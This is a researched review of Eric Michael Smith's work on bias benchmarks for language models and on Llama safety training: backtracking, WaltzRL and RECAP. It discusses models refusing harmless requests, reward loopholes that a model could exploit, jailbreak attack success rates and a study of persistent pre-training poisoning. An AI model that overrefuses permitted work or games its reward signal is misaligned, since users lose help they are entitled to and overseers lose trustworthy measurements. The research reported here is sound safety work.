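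RealToxicityPrompts has no demographic groups and measures only toxicity. For each of the other five tests, the team calculated a BiasScore, the percentage of groups whose rate of negative continuations might be above the model's overall rate on that test. The table shows the scores for one model from each family. LLaMA appears twice because the team ran it with two settings for picking the next token.

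| Model | BOLD | ToxiGen | AdvPromptSet | Regard | HolisticBiasR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 72% | 71% | 75% | 67% | 67% |
| OPT (175B) | 84% | 57% | 67% | 50% | 85% |
| BlenderBot 3 (175B) | 72% | 64% | 75% | 50% | 79% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 52% | 57% | 75% | 33% | 65% |
| LLaMA (7B), GPT-2's setting | 60% | 64% | 71% | 67% | 67% |
| LLaMA (7B), OPT's setting | 64% | 50% | 58% | 50% | 77% |

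The ranking depends on the test. OPT has the highest (worst) score on BOLD and HolisticBiasR but does better than GPT-2 on the other three. Switching LLaMA from GPT-2's setting to OPT's also raised its score by 10 points on HolisticBiasR and lowered it by 17 on Regard. The Regard scores move in steps of one-sixth, which suggests that the test has only six groups and that a single group can account for the whole 17-point drop.

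BiasScore also has a flaw that prevents its scores from being read as amounts of bias. A model that treated every group alike would score close to 100 percent. The metric counts a group unless the data show that the group's rate is no higher than the overall rate. For such a model the two rates would be equal, but random variation would usually keep the data from showing that the group's rate was no higher, so nearly all the groups would count.

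Esiobu and colleagues also tested three remedies, with similarly inconsistent results. One added instructions to the prompt. Another, self-debiasing, lowered the probability of tokens typical of biased text. The third, which they tried only on GPT-2, searched for a string of text that would steer the model when placed before the prompt.

Self-debiasing cut GPT-2's toxic and disrespectful continuations by an average of 46 percent. Added instructions worked better for BlenderBot 3, cutting them by 28 percent. But a lower overall rate did not always mean more equal treatment. On Regard, the instructions reduced BlenderBot 3's disrespectful continuations from 34.6 to 20.0 percent, but its BiasScore rose from 50 to 67 percent. Self-debiasing raised BlenderBot 3's BiasScore on four of the five tests, though human ratings suggested that both methods could reduce its bias.

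### Other languages

English sentence templates do not work in every language, because in many languages other words must change to match a person's gender. For *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Costa-jussà, Andrews, Smith and six colleagues (2023) therefore had professional linguists translate whole sentences. They used 118 descriptors and three templates to make 325 English sentences, and collected 20,459 sentences in 50 languages, with separate masculine and feminine versions where needed. They then tested one of Meta's translation models on 26 of the languages. On a measure of overlap with human translations, its translations from English scored about 8 points lower against the feminine versions than against the masculine ones. In Spanish, it made "I'm an alcoholic" masculine and "I'm a homemaker" feminine. Some of the gap may come from grammar, since the masculine plural for "friends" can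 also cover a mixed group.

Smith co-authored two related 2023 papers, both in the ACL Anthology. One found that translating HolisticBias into 164 languages added toxic language to up to 5 percent of sentences, depending on the language. The other found that a standard translation dataset mentions men more than women.

*Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024) returned to templates, translating the sentence patterns, nouns and descriptors separately and then combining them in each language. This gives researchers over 30 times as much data as before for studying gender bias. It is unclear how widely researchers used HolisticBias in 2025 and 2026, or whether another test has replaced it.

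### Criticism of template tests

A template test may reveal little about how a model behaves in a real product. Goldfarb-Tarrant and others made this point in a 2021 paper, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. Intrinsic metrics, such as Likelihood Bias, measure bias in the language model itself rather than in a task such as sorting job applications. Smith and colleagues cited this work without taking a side. They also cited another 2021 study, which found that reducing bias in a pre-trained model can also help in later tasks, and noted that HolisticBias can test dialogue directly. Testing dialogue only partly addresses the problem, because real users rarely say things like "I love half-timer grandmas."

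The template also affects the result, and the same classifier can look fairly even-handed with one template and very biased with another. The offensiveness classifier's scores for different descriptors had a standard deviation of 8.6 points with "I'm [NOUN PHRASE]." but 30.8 points with "I love [PLURAL NOUN PHRASE]." Esiobu and colleagues acknowledged that models are sensitive to the exact wording of a prompt and called for more varied sentences.

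HolisticBias's list of descriptors can only cover groups that someone thought to include. It uses American English and names few nationalities. It also does not combine descriptors, so it cannot test for bias against people who are, for example, both homeless and disabled. Smith and colleagues replied that a list at least shows which groups were chosen, while a method without one can miss a group without anyone noticing. They also invited additions, and by 2023 the dataset had grown to more than 472,000 sentences.

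Handwritten test sentences also have problems. Blodgett and others (2021) found inconsistencies and errors in CrowS-Pairs and another crowdsourced test, which Smith and colleagues gave as one reason to use templates. Qian and colleagues, who used both kinds of test, wrote that how best to measure fairness was "far from settled".

None of these numbers describe current assistants. ROBBIE tested models before any training on human feedback, because Smith and his colleagues did not know how much bias such training removes and how much it only hides.

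### Adina Williams and Melissa Hall

Williams is Smith's most frequent co-author on bias. dblp lists six papers they co-wrote through 2023: the Martha study, HolisticBias, the work on rewriting training data, ROBBIE, the study of gender in translation data, and Llama 2. Much of Williams's other research concerns gender in language, including the 2020 paper behind the gender classifier in the Martha study, a 2022 paper on translation systems that get a person's gender wrong even when the sentence makes it clear, and another 2022 paper on whether internet text uses "people" to mean men.

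Melissa Hall was the second author of HolisticBias, the only paper with Smith that dblp lists for Hall in those years.

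## Safety training for Llama and later models

Smith is a co-author of the papers on Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024), language models that Meta released for others to download and build on. Neither author list gives Smith's role. The Llama 3 list has several hundred names in two alphabetical groups, and Smith is in the first. Such a split usually separates core contributors from the rest.

Smith's contribution is clearer in four smaller papers from 2024 and 2025. Each tests a way to make language models safer without making them less useful, and each starts from at least one Llama model. Three of the four are missing from both dblp and the Hugging Face profile, and counting them brings the known total of Smith's papers to at least twenty-six.

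Safety training can make a model less useful. The usual fault is overrefusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. BlenderBot 3x had this problem when it began giving its stock safety reply in ordinary conversations.

### Adjustable safety and helpfulness

In *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models*, Tuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to adjust how helpful and how harmless its answers are. Smith is the third of eight authors. A scientist and a child who ask how to make a potion, for example, should probably get different answers. The method adds two numbers to the prompt, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, much as Smith's 2020 paper added the name of a style.

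The training data consisted of the model's own answers, several to each prompt. The two reward models that Meta had used to train Llama 2 scored every answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and the other for helpfulness. Tuan and colleagues kept only prompts with several extreme-scoring answers, because the model could have learned to ignore the scores if each prompt had come with only one answer. They rounded the extreme scores to 0.2 or 1.

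Their best method overall also used false settings. For a prompt x and an answer y with true settings s and false settings s′, training minimises

−log P(y | x, s) + P(y | x, s′)

The first term shrinks as the answer becomes more probable under the true settings. The second term grows if the answer is also probable under the false settings, so the model has to base its answer on the settings.

When the researchers only added settings to the existing chat model's prompt, raising a setting raised the matching score about half the time, as would be expected if the setting had no effect. After training, the score rose 72.7 percent of the time for safety and 65.1 percent for helpfulness. But the reward models used to calculate these figures had also labelled the training data. With different reward models, the figures were 61.6 and 60.3 percent, so the control was real but weak. The study had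 no human ratings.

Helpfulness was harder to control because the safety and helpfulness scores were correlated (0.58) in the training data. For example, the original reward models rated one refusal that recommended professional help as both very safe and very helpful, while the other reward models rated it unhelpful. The chat model also rarely wrote helpful but unsafe answers, so there were few to learn from. Using eight times as much data improved control over safety but not helpfulness.

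Tuan and colleagues left open how to decide which users get which setting. This may be the harder problem for a real product, since users can lie about who they are. A child could claim to be a scientist, for example.

### Backtracking

A language model cannot undo a token it has generated, and it tends to continue a harmful answer once it has started one. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for models to start the answer again. Smith and Jason Weston are its joint senior authors.

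The model learns to write a special reset token when its answer is going wrong. The software then shows the user only the text after that token. The earlier text stays in the model's context, which may help it write a safer answer. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one reset per answer, which let them use standard training methods.

The first stage was fine-tuning. The researchers took a prompt x with a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻, and used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to find an opening part u of the unsafe answer that was already harmful. Training then minimised the average of

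−log P(reset, y⁺ | x, u) − log P(y⁺ | x)

The first term trains the model to reset after a harmful opening and then answer safely. The second is ordinary training on safe answers. The harmful opening appears only as context, so the model is never trained to write it.

The second stage was preference tuning, for which Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. They ranked a harmful opening followed by a reset and a safe answer above the full unsafe answer, to encourage useful resets. They also discouraged needless resets by ranking a plain safe answer above one that broke off, reset and turned unsafe.

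Only about a tenth of the data, 1,367 pairs, concerned safety, while 12,260 pairs concerned general helpfulness. In early experiments, an even split had made the models much less helpful and barely safer.

Zhang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, starting from versions that had only been pre-trained. They tested the models on 1,033 prompts from four public safety datasets. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

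| Training | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Fine-tuning with resets | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO with resets | 6.1% | 1.5% |

For Llama, the last two rows correspond to about 54 and 15 unsafe answers. Fine-tuning alone had little effect because the models hardly ever used the new token. Llama reset in 0.2 percent of its answers after fine-tuning and in 49.9 percent after DPO. On a general helpfulness test scored out of 10, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 with resets, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

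The abstract reports that Llama improved from 6.1 to 1.5 percent, which doesn't match the table. The 6.1 is probably a mistake, since it is Gemma's rate with resets. Zhang and colleagues left it in the abstract when the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. According to the table, backtracking made Llama about three and a half times safer, rather than the four times reported in the abstract.

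Llama Guard 2 helped select the training data and also judged the test answers, so any kind of harm it tends to miss could have gone undetected in both.

In the main test, the models always chose the most probable token. When they instead picked tokens at random, weighted by probability, as many chatbots do, the share of Llama's answers that were unsafe rose to 14.4 percent without resets and 2.8 percent with them. Over ten tries per prompt, the model without resets gave at least one unsafe answer to 66 percent of the prompts, and the model with resets did so for 16 percent.

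Zhang and colleagues also tried four kinds of deliberate attack. These succeeded 62.5 to 85.0 percent of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 2.6 to 37.0 percent of the time against the one with resets. An attack built to defeat backtracking succeeded 21.0 percent of the time, less often than one of the existing attacks, so a stronger attack is probably possible. The researchers considered all the models far from adequately protected.

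*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which is on Smith's Hugging Face profile, found that a small amount of deliberately corrupted pre-training data can still affect a model after safety training.

On the safety prompts, resets would have made users wait about a second longer for the first visible word, and they reduced the output of useful text by about 12 percent. Some resets were unnecessary, because the model sometimes deleted one refusal only to write another. Making the reset token slightly less probable removed most of the delay and kept a similar level of safety, but making it much less probable doubled the share of unsafe answers. The model rarely reset in ordinary conversations, so the slowdown there was small.

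A full reset can also discard good work. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) give the example of pages of correct code that contain one offensive comment. Their model instead outputs the number of tokens to delete and continues from that point. This objection to full resets is good for long answers but weaker for the requests that Yiming Zhang and colleagues tested, where the whole answer usually has to be deleted. Sel and colleagues accept that a full reset can suit problems that appear early. One of their main tests compares their method with four others, but none uses a full reset, so the test doesn't show how much the more precise deletion improves on one.

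### WaltzRL

Many developers run a chatbot's answers through a separate safeguard model, which replaces any answer it flags with a refusal. This worsens overrefusal and deprives users of the harmless parts of an answer. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second model to suggest improvements. Smith is the third of ten authors. The method, WaltzRL, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes those that earn high rewards more probable.

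The conversation model and the feedback model both start as copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The conversation model drafts an answer, and the feedback model labels it as unsafe, an overrefusal or neither. If the label is "neither", the user gets the draft. Otherwise, the feedback model writes advice, and the conversation model revises the draft once.

The conversation model earns 1 for an answer that is safe and not an overrefusal, and 0 for any other. The feedback model earns the difference its advice makes:

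improvement = reward for the revised answer − reward for the draft

Suppose someone asks, "How can I steal someone's heart?"

| Draft | Revised answer | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Gives dating advice | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Refuses | Refuses again | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Gives dating advice | Refuses | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The feedback model's full reward also depends on whether its labels are correct and its output has the right format:

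reward = 0.65 × improvement × correct labels + 0.25 × correct labels + 0.1 × correct format

Each "correct" term is 1 or 0. As the formula is written, the −1 never takes effect, because the conversation model receives advice only if the feedback model finds fault with the draft. If the draft was good, the labels are wrong, and multiplying by 0 cancels the penalty. A false alarm still loses the feedback model the 0.25 for correct labels, but Zhang and colleagues dropped that term in the second half of training, so a false alarm then earned as much as leaving a good draft alone. They made the improvement score depend on correct labels because the labels became less accurate without this condition.

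The two models trained on 20,000 prompts, half of them disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset and half harmless requests from OR-Bench that look harmful. The feedback model trained alone first, to learn to spot faults while they were still common, and then both models trained together.

The table gives the results on separate test prompts from the same two collections. Llama Guard 4 is a later version of Meta's safety classifier.

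| System | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Overrefusals, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| With Llama Guard 4 | 16.0% | 48.7% |
| One model with reinforcement learning | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| The same, with Llama Guard 4 | 7.3% | 20.7% |
| Two models, no extra training | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 9.9% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on a single model accounts for much of WaltzRL's gain. Compared with the single trained model, WaltzRL reduced unsafe answers by about two-thirds but overrefusals by only 2 points. On FORTRESS, a test whose prompts were not used in training, unsafe answers fell from 40.4 percent for the original Llama model to 6.2 percent for WaltzRL. Overrefusals hardly changed, falling from 6.0 to 5.4 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the single trained model.

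Detailed advice mattered most for reducing overrefusal. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the original model the correct labels for its drafts and a standard sentence telling it what to fix, but it still refused 28.2 percent of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. They suggest that a model told to answer a risky-looking question also needs to be told why answering is safe.

A second model adds delay, but the trained feedback model intervened on only 6.7 percent of general prompts, down from 42.6 percent before training. Its labels were correct for 60.6 percent of OR-Bench answers, compared with 63.9 percent before training.

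Zhang and colleagues tested only English prompts and one round of feedback. They fixed their attacks in advance, and they note that attackers who adapt to a system do better. The classifier WildGuard both set the rewards and scored the safety and refusal tests, so some of the improvement could come from learning what WildGuard accepts.

### Recovering from flawed reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so they can go wrong in the working as well as in the answer. In their paper, Peng and colleagues try to teach these models to recover. Three of the paper's other authors also worked on WaltzRL, which lists "Eric Michael Smith" at the same lab. This is further evidence that the paper's "Eric Smith" is the same person.

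Peng and colleagues first tested how much the beginning of a model's reasoning affects the safety of its answer. They gave several models 313 harmful prompts, along with the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. A Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters largely followed the reasoning it was given. It answered safely 57.8 percent of the time on its own, 45.1 percent when it continued from a less safe model's reasoning, and 71.2 percent when it continued from a safer model's.

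The RECAP training method deliberately gives the model flawed reasoning to continue from. Some harmful prompts come with reasoning that leads towards a harmful answer, and some harmless prompts come with reasoning that leads towards a refusal. The reward depends on the final answer, so the model has to correct the reasoning to earn it.

For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and training compares each answer's reward Rᵢ with the rest of the group:

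Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes an answer more probable if its Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative. The calculation leaves out the inserted words, so the model doesn't learn to produce the flawed reasoning itself. The method skips a prompt if every answer in its group fails or every answer does well, because there is nothing useful to compare.

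The training set had 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. The maths problems never had flawed starts. The table shows the results for the Llama-based model. "Standard training" means the same reinforcement learning without flawed starts.

| Test | Original | Standard training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful prompts | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
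| The same prompts with a flawed start | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers on WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness on harmless prompts (XSTest) | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Maths problems (MATH500) | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

The WildJailbreak result matters more than the one in the second row because WildJailbreak's prompts had no inserted reasoning. The model had apparently learned something more general than how to handle the exact situation it trained on. RECAP also avoided the overrefusal that standard training caused in this model. In a larger model with 14 billion parameters, standard training didn't cause overrefusal, and both methods scored 96.8 percent on XSTest.

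When Peng and colleagues started the model off with safe reasoning instead of flawed reasoning, it became less safe than with standard training, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning. Safety also fell when every safety prompt came with a flawed start, because the model never learned to begin well on its own. They settled on inserting flawed reasoning in half the cases, at a length of 500 words.

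Even after three rounds of attempts to return it to flawed reasoning, the RECAP model gave safe answers 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.7 percent after standard training. These results are strong, but they come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the main two had weak safety training to begin with. Peng and colleagues left other languages and images for later work. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a model could earn it with a safe answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning.

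### Papers from 2026

The revised paper by Peng and colleagues is the only known publication from 2026 with Smith's name on it. Larger safety reports may not identify individual contributions. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026 for one of the company's newer models, lists teams as its authors, so the author line doesn't show whether Smith took part.
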